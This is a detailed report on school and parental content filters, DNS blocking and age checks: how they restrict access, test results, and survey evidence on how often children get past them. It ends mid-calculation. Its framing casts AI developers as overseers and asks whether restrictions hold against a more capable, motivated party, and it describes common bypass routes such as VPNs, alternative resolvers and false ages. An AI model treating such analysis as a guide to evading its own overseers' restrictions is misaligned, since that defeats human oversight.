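# Do access restrictions hold against a more capable and motivated party? The evidence from school and parental content filters

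## How content filters and parental controls restrict access

A content filter is software or a network service that blocks web pages or apps by their address, category or content. Parental controls are settings or apps that parents use to limit a child's content, apps, contacts or screen time. Schools and families use both to keep children away from pornography, gambling and other material the adults consider unsuitable. Both are access restrictions, which block a party from reaching something rather than persuade or train that party not to want it. The overseer is whoever sets the restriction, such as a parent, a school, a regulator or the developer of an AI system, and the controlled party is whoever it is meant to restrict.

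Children often understand the technology better than the adults who use it to restrict them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer et al., 2026), a review of ways to keep minors off unsuitable services, cites research finding that some parents even ask their children to help set up parental controls. How much this advantage matters depends partly on where the restriction operates and what it can detect from there.

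### From the device to the site

When a thirteen-year-old types the address of a video site into a laptop, the request passes through several systems before anything appears on the screen, and any of them can block it. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, sorts these systems into endpoints (the child's device and the site's server), the network between them, and the lookup services that one endpoint uses to find the other.

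Some controls run on the child's device. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link let a parent decide what the child can open, and can hold a request until the parent approves it. Encryption protects data only between the device and the server, so software on the device can in principle read everything. Partly for this reason, Barnes and colleagues recommend filtering at the endpoint wherever possible. The drawback is that the filter depends on a device the child holds. The child can get the control switched off or use a different device. A parent or school that keeps administrator rights makes the control much harder to switch off, and can also prevent the child from installing a VPN. VPNs and proxies relay traffic through another computer, which hides the real destination from the local filter. Lueks and colleagues therefore consider parental controls harder to bypass than a website's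 age check, provided that parents turn them on and configure them correctly.

Some browsers check addresses against a list of malicious sites before loading them, and a school can manage the browser settings on its own laptops. But a browser can also bypass a filter that works on lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into the numerical address of a server. Some browsers can send these lookups, in encrypted form, to a service other than the one the school has chosen, even if the child never meant to avoid the filter. APNIC's *Appropriate access and methods to ensure are changing* (2025), which includes advice for schools, warns administrators to make sure that the browser is not overriding their filtered lookup in this way.

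The lookup runs through the Domain Name System (DNS). A server called a resolver, usually the internet provider's or the school's, receives the name and returns the address. A DNS filter compares the name with a list and, if it finds a match, gives a false answer or none. The main limitation, according to Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025), is that the resolver receives only the domain, because the lookup happens before the browser asks for a particular page. The filter can therefore block all of a blogging platform or none of it. Encrypting the lookup hides the name from everyone along the way but not from the resolver, so the usual bypass is to use a different resolver. About 21 percent of internet users worldwide already use public resolvers, according to Aaron's slides on *SAC127* (2026), and they have reasons other than evading a filter, such as reliability and security.

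Once the laptop has the site's IP address, it opens a connection across the school or home network. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so equipment on the network cannot read the page, or even the part of the web address after the domain. It can usually still read the site's name, which the browser sends unencrypted in its opening message. According to *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), filters used to read the certificate with which a server identifies itself, and came to rely on the site's name after a newer version of the encryption protocol hid the certificate. In March 2026, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues published *RFC 9849*, an internet standard for encrypting the name as well.

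Campling and his co-authors are not neutral about this. Their document is an individual draft, not a standard, and two of them list Broadcom, which sells network security products, as their employer. But Rescorla and colleagues, who want the name hidden for privacy, agree with them on the technical point. They call the name "the primary explicit signal available to observers" where lookups are encrypted and many sites share a server.

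When the new encryption hides a site's name from a school, the school can turn it off in browsers it manages, or remove from its DNS answers the data that a browser needs to start it. The school can also send all traffic through a gateway that decrypts each connection, inspects it and encrypts it again. This works only if the device trusts the gateway's certificate, which a school can arrange on its own laptops but not easily on a pupil's phone. Campling and colleagues expect that some institutions will have to ban personal devices from their networks or insist on installing software on them.

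Users typically bypass a network filter with a relay. If the laptop connects through a VPN, the school can see an encrypted connection to the VPN but not the video site. The school can block the relays it knows about, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this approach is limited in principle. Traffic to a relay hidden behind a legitimate site looks the same as ordinary traffic to that site, so a filter that permits everything not on its list cannot block the relay without also blocking the site. They write that "nearly any authorized avenue of communication can be used as a transport." The one practical obstacle they mention is that such a relay needs special software on the user's machine. Device controls can block that software, which is a good reason to combine them with network filters.

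The internet provider can filter lookups and site names for all its customers, and in some countries it must offer parents such a service or has incentives to. It can also block by numerical address, which a connection has to reveal even when everything else in it is encrypted. Many unrelated sites may share an address, so blocking one site can block others. Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2025) gives the example of a pirate streaming site and a small online shop on the same server, where blocking the first also blocks the second. Users can get around a provider's filter by changing resolvers or using a relay, as they can with a school's. The filter also covers only the provider's own network, so it doesn't apply when a phone switches from the home connection to another company's mobile data.

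A request that gets this far reaches the video site, which can run an age check. An age check is any test of a user's age, from a self-declared birth date to facial age estimation or an identity document. *Understanding of user needs and problems* (Smirnova, Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) distinguishes age checks from parental controls by who operates them, the service or the parents. Encryption hides nothing from the site, which is the other end of the connection, but the site still lacks information about who is sitting at the laptop.

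Users can bypass an age check with a VPN, which makes them seem to come from a country without the rule. An adult or older friend can also pass the check for a child, or set up an account and hand it over. If the site stores the result, the friend may only need to help once in a long while, but if it checks on every visit, the friend has to be there each time. Lueks and colleagues point out that better cryptography does little to prevent this, because the check works correctly but the wrong person takes it. They treat these bypasses as setting an upper bound on what any age check can achieve.

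### Lists, categories and page inspection

Any filter needs a rule for what to block. A blocklist blocks the sites on it and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the sites on it. The choice determines whether users can reach the many sites nobody has reviewed. Blocklists need constant upkeep and still lag, since the operator of a blocked site can register a new name and point it at the same server almost immediately. An allowlist avoids this problem and is much stronger against a determined child, but it is close to useless for a fifteen-year-old with a research assignment. Unacceptable content can also still get through an allowlist, because, as Barnes and colleagues note, people who want to post it may target sites with acceptable content.

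Schools rely on category lists because few could sort the web by hand. A vendor assigns sites to categories such as gambling or social media, and the school decides which categories to block. This takes little work and covers many sites, but a category usually applies to a whole site. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in Northern California, told The Markup that she could not open a Slate article about LGBTQ+ rights because her school's filter blocked all of Slate (*Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*, 2025).

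A filter that inspects the words or images on each page could make finer decisions, such as allowing one Slate article and blocking another. It needs the page in unencrypted form, so it has to run on the device or on a gateway that decrypts traffic. Such a gateway reduces privacy because it can expose a teacher's online banking as well as a student's web searches.

### Who runs the controls, and how common they are

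In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2000, gives schools a strong reason to filter. The FCC's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)* explains that schools and libraries may not receive discounted internet service through the federal E-Rate programme unless they certify that they have an internet safety policy that includes a filter. Companies such as Securly, which *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) cites, sell products to help schools comply.

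Most schools restrict more than the Act requires. According to *CIPA*, guidance from USAC, the body that administers E-Rate, the filter must cover obscene images, child pornography and, on computers that minors use, images harmful to minors (anyone under 17). Local authorities such as the school board decide what else is inappropriate. Staff may switch the filter off for an adult with a lawful purpose. Schools must also monitor what minors do online and teach them about appropriate behaviour there.

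Auditors checking compliance with the Act ask for evidence that the filter "was installed and was working during the funding year." USAC suggests a sample of the provider's reports on blocked sites, or logs of the hours the filter was on. A school could produce these records even if half its students were getting past the filter, so compliance is rather poor evidence that the filter stops them, though it is good evidence that the school has one.

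Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025), in *Out of Step*, surveyed 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,028 parents and 1,316 high school students for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. Of the teachers, 97 percent said that their school used filtering or blocking software. Only 74 percent of the parents said so, probably mainly because some didn't know about the software. Teachers also reported blocking well beyond the Act's requirements. Of the teachers, 92 percent said that their school blocked explicit material, and 73 percent said that it blocked social media. The answers date from June to August 2024, according to CDT's slides for *Out of Step* (2025), so they describe schools before the newest encryption standard.

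A school's filter can apply to a student through a school-issued device, the school's network or a school account. When a student is using none of these, the filter doesn't apply, and restricting access is up to the parents.

Parents use the controls available to them much less consistently. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Family Online Safety Institute in which about 47 percent of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. That figure is second-hand, and "full use" is a stricter test than having a filter, so it isn't directly comparable to the 97 percent for schools. Many parents who leave the controls off do so on purpose. In a 2023 Ipsos survey cited in the same review, 60 percent of non-users said they trusted their children to make good decisions online.

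### Four ways a restriction fails

If a student can watch a video from a site that the school blocks, the restriction has failed. It could have failed in four different ways, and the remedy for one is often useless against another.

The filter may have misclassified the material. Underblocking means letting through material that should be blocked. In this case, the video might have been on a new domain that the vendor had not yet listed. Overblocking means blocking material that should be allowed. When Siddique's Spanish teacher built a lesson around links to Telemundo, the Spanish-language broadcaster, every link brought up a picture of a padlock. About 70 percent of the students and teachers in the CDT survey said that filters had got in the way of assignments. Better lists help reduce both errors, but stricter rules generally reduce underblocking while increasing overblocking.

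A restriction can also fail because someone set it up wrongly or never enforced it, which a more accurate filter list would not fix. Examples include a parent leaving the controls off and a school's browsers sending their DNS lookups elsewhere. Another is a software update that turns on encryption of site names without anyone at the school choosing it. Campling and colleagues stress that this differs from a VPN, which a user typically turns on deliberately.

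Only the third failure is a bypass, in which the student deliberately gets past a working restriction. Three-quarters of the teachers in the CDT survey said students had used workarounds, but a teacher could answer yes because of one student or half the class.

The last possibility is that the student got the same material elsewhere, without going through the filter. The student may have loaded the video over a phone's mobile connection or saved it at home the night before. Siddique does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. The school network's rules can't block anything accessed this way, and the school's logs would show nothing unusual.

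### Accident, intent and ability

How much each failure matters depends on what the child was trying to do. A child may reach restricted material by accident, after mistyping an address or following a link without knowing where it leads, or may go looking for it. *SAC127*, a 2025 report on DNS blocking by the security committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, describes such blocking as an attempt to prevent access "through the most common and convenient pathway." A child who comes across the material by accident is on that pathway, so only misclassification or a faulty set-up will let it through. A child who is looking for the material can leave the pathway, which makes all four failures possible. The same filter can therefore work well against accidental exposure and badly against a child who is looking for the material, so a single figure for its effectiveness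 may not be accurate for either case.

Children who deliberately seek something also differ in skill and determination, which are separate properties. Aaron concludes that DNS blocking may mostly affect people who are "less technically savvy", while *SAC127* warns that "determined users" can still reach the content. A controlled party is more capable than its overseer when it can better understand and change the system that carries the restriction. The skill gap is the difference in relevant technical ability between them. The controlled party is more motivated when it will spend more time and effort, and take more risk, to get past the restriction than the overseer will to keep it in place.

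A sixteen-year-old might configure the family's router, including its filter, because neither parent knows how. She is more capable than her parents and could undo the filter in a minute, but she isn't especially motivated and has never bothered, because it blocks nothing she wants. Her eleven-year-old brother is more motivated than their parents, because all his friends are on an app he is too young for and he thinks about it daily. But he is much less capable than they are and could not say what a router does.

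The parents might reasonably worry more about the brother. He cannot reconfigure anything, but he can borrow a friend's phone or ask an older cousin to pass the age check for him. He can also use tools that other people have made. The Internet Society observes that VPNs have become mainstream and make it easier for people without technical knowledge to bypass a block. Its report also describes how, when Turkey used DNS blocking against Twitter in 2014, people spray-painted the address of an unfiltered public resolver on walls, where passers-by could copy it without knowing what a resolver was.

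## How filters perform in controlled tests

In a controlled test, the testers choose pages in advance, decide which ones the filter should block, request them all and count the errors. They can also try the same set of bypasses on each product. Errors are harder to count in a school, because nobody has a list of every unsuitable page that students tried to open.

An Australian government pilot in 2009 tested filters running at internet providers. It is still unusual in having tested the same services for both accuracy and resistance to bypass. Its accuracy scores are now mostly of historical interest, because providers could then read the full address of most pages, which encryption now hides from them.

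### The Australian pilot of 2009

The Australian government wanted every internet provider in the country to block a list of overseas web pages kept by the media regulator, ACMA. Stephen Conroy, the communications minister, commissioned Enex TestLab to test filters at nine providers. According to Crikey's *Internet filters can block ACMA’s blacklist so what* (2009), the list held 1,175 addresses at the end of September 2009. Just over half led to "refused classification" material, which is content outside every permitted rating, and most of the rest led to sexually explicit material rated for adults.

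All nine providers eventually blocked every address on the list. Some filters first needed adjusting because they could not handle addresses that were very long or contained spaces, colons or question marks, according to iTnews' *Government ignores Enex warning on over-blocking*. Telstra, the country's largest telecoms company, ran its own trial outside the pilot and blocked all 10,000 addresses on its list.

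Six of the nine providers also filtered wider categories, such as gambling, nudism and sex. Enex tested these six against two lists of its own, which the filter vendors had not seen. The filters blocked between 78.8 and 84.65 percent of the pages on the first list, which were all unsuitable. The second list contained harmless pages about subjects such as animals, cooking and government. Enex included references to sperm whales and robin redbreasts to expose crude filters. The filters wrongly blocked between 2.44 and 3.37 percent of the harmless pages. Enex considered these rates high and would have called anything below 2 percent low.

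The six results may not be independent. According to *Green light for internet filter plans* (rene, 2009), a post on an Australian mailing list, one vendor's reported comments implied that all six providers were using its product. If so, the narrow range of scores shows that one product performed consistently in six installations, not how well filters in general performed.

Enex then tried 37 bypass techniques against each service. One service stopped only four of them, about 11 percent, and at least one other stopped fewer. North Coast Voices' *Mandatory National ISP-Level Internet Filtering* (2009) reprints part of a letter by Mark Newton, a critic of the plan, that cites results from Enex's report. Newton wrote that services blocking only the official list stopped 8.1 to 16.2 percent of the techniques, which is three to six of the 37.

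The services with wider filters stopped more bypass techniques, but none stopped them all. *Mandatory ISP-Level Filtering report released* (Lohman, 2009) quotes Enex's explanation that filtering extra categories let providers make some common techniques difficult. Enex also found that stronger measures against bypass tended to slow the connection more. A provider that wanted to stop more techniques would therefore have had to slow the service for all its customers, including those who never tried to bypass the filter.

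*Net nannies take on the freedom fighters* (Sharp, 2010) quotes Enex's overall conclusion that "a technically competent user could, if they wished, circumvent the filtering technology." Telstra took the same view, so in its own trial it did not test whether users could bypass the filters.

The government conceded this in official answers to common questions, quoted in *Conroy announcement on filtering* (Davies, 2009), and added that filtering was no "silver bullet". Conroy had watched an hour-long demonstration of bypass techniques at Enex's laboratory in June 2009, according to the parliamentary answers in Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Senate answers shed some more light on filter*. He also confirmed that providers would not have to block their customers' bypass attempts. He claimed that the filter reduced the risk of people coming across the material inadvertently. The pilot's results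 are compatible with that claim, although Enex did not measure how often this happened. The government later withdrew the plan.

About two-thirds of the customers who answered a survey said they would probably or definitely keep using the additional filtering. But most of the providers were very small, and one had only 15 participants. The customers had also all opted in, so their answers are a poor guide to how the filter would fare in a household where someone wants to get rid of it.

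### Why a filter can score 100 percent and then 11 percent

When Enex directly requested a page from the official list, the filter had to match the requested address to the same address on its list, which is easy for a computer. The early failures came from unusual characters in the addresses, and once the vendors had dealt with those, little else could go wrong.

A bypass changes the request so that the filter no longer finds a match on its list. If the request goes through a proxy, for example, the filter checks the proxy's address, which is probably not on the list. The page can then load even if the list is complete and the matching is perfect. None of the filters in the pilot worked on instant messaging, chat rooms or peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users exchange files directly, because that traffic was never compared with the list.

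A score of 100 percent on the list test is almost no guide to the score on the bypass test. The vendors could fix their problems with the list because they knew exactly what was on it, but they could not prepare in the same way for every technique that users might find. A longer or more accurate list would not have helped much.

The 11 percent is a share of techniques, and a user needs only one that works. If the filter stopped four of the 37 techniques, and someone who could carry out all of them tried two at random, the chance that it would stop both attempts is 4/37 × 3/36, or slightly under 1 percent. Even if a filter stopped 30 of the 37, someone who tried five at random would get past it about two times in three.

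Real users do not choose techniques at random, and many could not carry out most of them without help. The bypass test shows which techniques work, but not how many children will find and use one.

### Newer tests of home filters

AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) covers six free DNS filters, which block a site by refusing to look up its name. Two computer magazines commissioned the test from AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software. In July 2025, its testers set up each service according to the provider's instructions, turned on the adult-content filter and requested 1,000 adult websites. Yandex Family DNS blocked 92 percent of them, CleanBrowsing 84 percent, DNS4EU 83 percent, NextDNS 68 percent, dns0.eu 66 percent and Control D 52 percent.

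All six services offer to block adult content, so a parent choosing among them would have had little reason to expect such different results. The test conditions were also the most favorable for the filters, with correct settings and nobody trying to get past them.

Parental-control apps face a stricter standard. AV-Comparatives certifies an app only if it blocks at least 95 percent of pornographic sites and none of the child-friendly sites in the test, and it reports that established products often manage this. The better scores are unsurprising, since an app on the child's device can sometimes examine individual pages, images or search results. Apps are also harder to bypass because they often have password protection and can block other apps.

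Blocking 95 percent of sites protects very well against accidental exposure, but much less well against a child who will try another site when one fails. If a child tried ten sites at random from a list like the one in the DNS test, an app that blocked exactly 95 percent would let through at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. The figure is about 57 percent for the best of the six DNS filters and over 99 percent for the worst. These calculations probably understate the filters' performance somewhat, because children are likely to try well-known sites first, and vendors are more likely to have listed those. But they show how a determined child can take advantage of underblocking without bypassing the filter.

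None of the DNS filters blocked any of the 200 child-friendly sites that AV-Comparatives tested for overblocking. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the filters rarely overblock. A filter that wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of such sites would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. Sites made for children are also easy to classify, unlike pages about sexual health, art or breast cancer. The sperm whale example from Enex's test was closer to these harder cases.

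Laboratory tests are also much easier to run than tests in homes and schools. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, wrote that before 2025 the latest published study of how well filtering software works was a British one from 2017. This claim leaves out laboratory work such as AV-Comparatives' yearly certification. The foundation itself surveyed 1,001 parents who use content blockers, but parents can report only the failures they notice.

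### Underblocking, overblocking and base rates

A simple filter might count suspicious words on a page and block the page if the count passes a threshold. A low threshold blocks most pornography but also many biology pages. A higher threshold lets through more of both. The filter can reduce both kinds of error only with better information, such as the context in which a word appears. More sophisticated filters have the same tradeoff whenever they can't classify a page with certainty.

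Enex reported that filters catching more unsuitable material also blocked more harmless material. According to rene, the products in an earlier Enex test for ACMA missed only 2 to 13 percent of unsuitable material but wrongly blocked 1.3 to 7.8 percent of harmless material. In the 2009 pilot, the filters missed more, between 15.35 and 21.2 percent, but their worst rate of overblocking was less than half as high. The products were apparently different, so the trade-off may not explain the whole difference. Enex also described the pilot's results as an improvement on its previous testing, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, at least for catching unsuitable pages.

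Whether an overblocking rate of around 3 percent is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are for unsuitable pages. Suppose students at a school make 10,000 page requests, 1 percent of them for unsuitable pages. The school's filter performs roughly as the filters in the pilot did, catching 80 percent of unsuitable pages and wrongly blocking 3 percent of harmless ones.

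| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable pages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The filter blocks 377 requests, and 297 of them (79 percent) are for harmless pages, so a student who sees the block page has usually been blocked by mistake.

In general, if *u* is the share of requests that are unsuitable, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then the harmless share of everything it blocks is

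*w*(1 − *u*) / [*w*(1 − *u*) + *cu*].

Catching more unsuitable pages hardly changes the result. If the filter caught all 100, 297 of its 397 blocks, or 75 percent, would still be of harmless pages. Reducing *w* helps far more, but *w* would have to fall to about 0.8 percent for half of the blocks to be correct. At 1.5 percent, which is still compatible with AV-Comparatives' perfect scores on 200 sites, 65 percent of the blocks would be mistakes. The base rate matters just as much. If 10 percent of requests were for unsuitable pages, only a quarter of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

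The 3 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary browsing, because Enex chose its harmless pages partly to cause errors and many of the pages students open are on large sites that vendors have already classified. But a school's base rate may be well below 1 percent, which would have the opposite effect on the result.

An older American study shows what happens when the base rate is close to zero. The study, published by the digital rights group EFF, looked at web pages related to the curriculum that states require schools to teach. Only 1 to 3 percent of the pages that filtering software blocked fitted the categories that the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to block, so the study reported overblocking rates of 97 to 99 percent. These rates are shares of the blocked pages, not of all the curriculum pages. Schools may choose to block more than the law requires, so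 some of these blocks could have been deliberate. But a page about a school subject is so rarely obscene that nearly any block will be an error by the legal standard.

### What British providers blocked

In 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, announced that Britain's four largest internet providers had agreed to install family filters and promote them to their customers, according to Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*. Researchers could then look for errors in live services instead of in a trial.

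Rowe and King (2015) studied the filters of UK broadband and mobile providers in *An investigation into the performance of UK internet providers’ web filters*, a Lancaster University working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They used data from automated probes to see which sites each filter blocked, which categories it got wrong, and how its accuracy changed over time. They found both overblocking and underblocking, so the errors in the Australian pilot were not limited to a trial or to one vendor.

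In a 2014 British test of 100,000 websites, Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, found that filters blocked 19 percent of them, including political blogs, car dealerships and feminist sites. Netimperative's *UK porn filters ‘wrongly blocking fifth of all internet’* (2014) described all of this blocking as wrongful in its headline. But the 19 percent includes every blocked site, and some were presumably pornography. To calculate an overblocking rate, somebody has to judge which of the sites should have been available.

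The same group later worked on a project with the VPN review site Top10VPN. Top10VPN's *ISP Website Blocks* reports that filters blocked over 760,000 of the 35 million websites tested, or about 2 percent, which is very different from the earlier figure. Filters may have improved in the meantime, but the choice of sites probably explains much of the difference. Neither percentage is a very useful measure of accuracy.

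The complaints are better evidence, because a provider that lifts a block after a complaint has in effect accepted that the block was a mistake. Open Rights Group analysed 1,881 requests to unblock sites, sent through its online tool since 2017. Top10VPN counts more than 1,300 blocks that the project got reversed, and over 400 charity, school and social support websites that filters had blocked. Top10VPN has a commercial interest in making filters look bad, since its readers are shopping for VPNs, but the reversals do not depend on its judgement. They also understate the number of mistaken blocks, because a site's owner may never learn that some households cannot open it.

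### Overblocking in schools as a reason to bypass

Overblocking seems to be common in American schools. About 70 percent of students in the Center for Democracy & Technology survey reported disrupted assignments, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 2 or 3 percent of pages wrongly blocked in Enex's test. Students make thousands of requests, and one blocked page in a year could be enough for a student to answer yes, so most students could encounter overblocking even if the error rate per page is low.

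The survey and the laboratory tests also define a mistake differently. A laboratory counts an error when a filter blocks a page outside the categories it is supposed to cover. If a school blocks all social media and a teacher sets homework that uses a video from a social media site, the filter has worked as configured, but the student still can't do the homework. To fix this, the school would have to block fewer categories or let teachers make exceptions quickly, because better classification would not help.

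Overblocking plausibly gives students a reason to bypass the filter, but the evidence is thin. The clearest case is Aleeza Siddique, the Californian student who prefers to do her homework away from the school's Wi-Fi to avoid the filter. But she is only one student, and using another connection is not strictly a bypass.

The survey does not show why students used workarounds, and they may mainly have wanted games or social media. Asking students why they bypassed a filter, or comparing bypass attempts before and after a school relaxed the categories it blocks, would give better evidence.

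Even if schoolwork accounts for only a small share of bypasses, it could weaken the restriction more than that share suggests. A student who sets up a VPN to open a news article can use it for everything else the school blocks, and she has a respectable explanation if a teacher asks. An official request to unblock the article would avoid this if someone acted on it before the assignment was due, which may be the next morning. British providers had still not resolved 27.6 percent of the unblock requests from 2018 when Top10VPN published its count.

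## How often children get past filters and age checks

Researchers estimate how many children get past a restriction by surveying children or examining records of their online activity. Surveys are much more common, and the most informative recent ones come from the United Kingdom and deal mainly with age checks. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and some other harmful material to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age checks, such as facial age estimation or a match with a photo ID. Asking users for their birth date does not qualify, although many services still rely on it.

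### The UK government's survey

The government's technology department commissioned the polling company BMG Research to find out how children were responding. For *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), BMG surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels in the second half of May 2026. Of these, 2,029 formed a nationally representative sample. BMG added the other 270, all recent VPN users, to study VPN use more closely, and weighted them so that they did not inflate the totals. Usually a parent answered some questions and then handed the device to the child, but 217 of the 16- and 17-year-olds took part without a parent.

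Of all the children, 39 percent said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14 percent said they had tried and failed. About three in four of those who tried had succeeded. This rate is per child, so a child who failed at four checks and got past the fifth counts as a success. Another 19 percent said they had never come across an age check. Among the 78 percent who remembered meeting one, roughly half had got past one.

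The share of children who had succeeded was 28 percent at ages 11 and 12, and 43 percent at both ages 13 to 15 and ages 16 and 17. Because the question covered a child's whole life, the identical figures for the two older groups suggest either that few children start after about 15 or that today's younger teenagers started earlier than the older ones did.

Fifty-three percent of children had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check. Of all children, 37 percent had done so because the service had no check, and 34 percent because they knew the check would be easy to get around. The share who had tried to get past a check, successfully or not, was also 53 percent, but this is a separate measure.

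Choosing a site with no age check counts as going elsewhere rather than as a bypass. The figure probably overstates how many children went elsewhere for restricted material because, as BMG Research acknowledges, some may have been thinking of services that don't need a check. Online games, messaging apps and shopping were the most common choices among children who had picked a service without one.

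### Mostly weak checks

Children meet the weakest age checks most often. Of all the children, 57 percent had ticked a box to confirm their age and 56 percent had entered a birth date. Only 45 percent had met a stronger check, such as facial age estimation, an ID upload or a payment card.

Among the children who had got past a check, 63 percent had pretended to be someone else (usually someone older), 27 percent had used settings or tools that made them appear to be in a different country, and 22 percent had used another method. Children could give more than one answer. Of those who had pretended, 45 percent said they had entered a false birth date, the most common approach. Far fewer had used a parent's or relative's identity details (11 percent), someone else's (5 percent), or an altered image or disguise (6 percent).

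BMG Research concludes that most of the bypasses involved checks that only ask for the user's age. This is very likely true, but the evidence is indirect, because it comes from the checks children had met and the methods they chose to describe. Perhaps 15 percent of all children have used a method that could defeat a stronger check. Borrowed identities and disguises account for at most 22 percent of the children who had pretended to be a different age, or about 5 percent of all children, and another 10 percent of all children had changed their apparent location. The total is uncertain because some children will have done both and others never described what they did.

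The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a strong check would work. It combines children who got past a facial scan with children who entered a false birth year, and the second group was probably much larger. Children also see a difference between strong and weak checks. Of those who had been asked to upload ID, 86 percent thought it was effective at stopping people their age, while 54 percent of those who had been asked to tick a box thought that was not effective.

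### How far to trust the answers

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 39 percent by only about two points either way. The more serious doubt is whether the children answered honestly. Most of the seven specialists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online* considered the survey well conducted. Siamak Shahandashti, a computer security researcher at the University of York, cautioned that a questionnaire can only measure what people say they do, which may differ substantially from what they do.

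Children have an obvious reason to under-report when a parent is present. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared this to confessing to speeding with a police officer in the passenger seat. Ekaterina Hertog of the University of Oxford also thought the true rates could be higher. Some teenagers may exaggerate, especially when no parent is there. Comparing the 217 older teenagers who took part alone with the 568 whose parents went first would give a rough idea of the effect, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

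BMG Research also asked parents what they knew. In 14 percent of all cases, the child reported getting past a check and the parent was unaware of it. That is a little over a third of the reported successes, so in most of the others the parent presumably already knew. This could mean that most children had little to hide, but we would also expect it if children whose parents did not know chose not to report getting past a check.

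Junade Ali, a fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, found an error in BMG Research's analysis. BMG had reported that 15 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds used a VPN while their parents reported none in the household, compared with 9 percent of all children, and concluded that such use was particularly common among older teenagers. But 217 of the older teenagers took part without a parent, so every VPN user among them counted as using one without a parent reporting it. Among those whose parents did answer, Ali calculated a figure of 9.3 percent, about the same as for all children. The error does not affect the 39 percent figure, but it removes the evidence that older teenagers are more likely to use VPNs without their parents' knowledge.

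Ali also pointed out that few children said they had got past a check by using a VPN. Of the 890 children (after weighting) who had got past one, 93 said they had used a VPN to appear to be in another country, and 301 said they had entered a false birth date.

BMG Research's 27 percent would be about 240 children, which is more than the 93 because it includes everyone who selected "settings or tools" from a list. The 93 apparently comes from a follow-up question that asked children to describe what they had done. Many declined to answer it. Of those who did answer, 60 percent named a VPN. If the same were true of the children who declined, about 144 of the 890 would have used one, or 16 percent. That is about 6 percent of all children aged 11 to 17.

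### Why Ofcom's figures are lower

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, published much lower figures in the same year. Two of them are 5 percent, but they come from different studies and measure different things.

The first appears in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). In March 2026, Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 in Great Britain, and 5 percent said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The government's survey covered the same ages, so the difference comes mostly from the question and hardly at all from the sample. Ofcom's figure leaves out children who had only entered a false birth date or had last used a VPN for this purpose a year earlier.

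The fair comparison is therefore with the children in the government's survey who had ever used a VPN to get past an age check, probably about 6 percent, or with the 10 percent who had changed their apparent location by any means.

Ofcom's 5 percent may also be somewhat low. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 25 percent of children in the VPN survey had used a VPN in the past six months, including 11 percent who did not say why. If these children had the same mix of reasons as the 14 percent who did explain, the 5 percent would rise to about 9 percent. The two surveys therefore agree reasonably well on VPNs.

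Ofcom also reports that 16 percent of children said they could get round age gates and 5 percent said they had done so. This other 5 percent figure is harder to reconcile. It is apparently not limited to VPNs. It seems to cover children from the age of 8, but leaving out the 8- to 10-year-olds would raise it only to about 7 percent, even if none of them had ever got round an age gate.

The wording probably matters more. BMG Research counted ticking a box and entering a birth date as age checks, whereas a child who hears "age gate" may think only of face scans. The time period may also differ, since Ofcom's main tracking survey asks children only about the previous four weeks.

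The 5 percent is very unlikely to include most false birth dates. In the same report, 45 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds said they used TikTok and 52 percent said they used WhatsApp, both of which have a minimum age of at least 13. Some of these children will have used a parent's account or had a parent set one up for them, but many must have given a false age at some point, and they evidently did not think of this as getting round a restriction.

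Ofcom describes bypass as apparently low but warns that children may under-report it. The government's 39 percent is the better figure for children lying about their age, and 5 to 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many use VPNs to defeat age checks.

Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, reports no evidence that children have turned to VPNs to get around the new checks. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million when the rules began, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025, according to Ofcom figures that BMG Research cites. Nobody knows how many of the extra users were children. In the government's survey, 54 percent of the children who had used a VPN had started within the past year. This is weak evidence that they were responding to the new checks, because most of a 14-year-old's online habits are fairly recent anyway.

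However, an Internet Matters survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 found that 32 percent had bypassed an age check in the previous two months, according to a second-hand account, Startupniti's *UK survey reveals children bypass age checks, parents often permit it*. This is compatible with the finding about VPNs if most of the children used simpler methods. But it is surprisingly high compared with the 39 percent of older children who told BMG Research they had ever bypassed one. Either children who bypass checks do so very often, or the two surveys counted different things.

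### An estimate for filters at school and home

Surveys provide much less evidence about the filters on school and home networks than about age checks, but the government's survey allows a rough estimate. In it, 26 percent of children had used a VPN at some time. Of the users, 27 percent gave reaching certain websites, apps or games as a reason, and 40 percent of those said that the content was blocked on their school or home network. Multiplying these gives

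0.26 × 0.27 × 0.40 ≈ 0.028,

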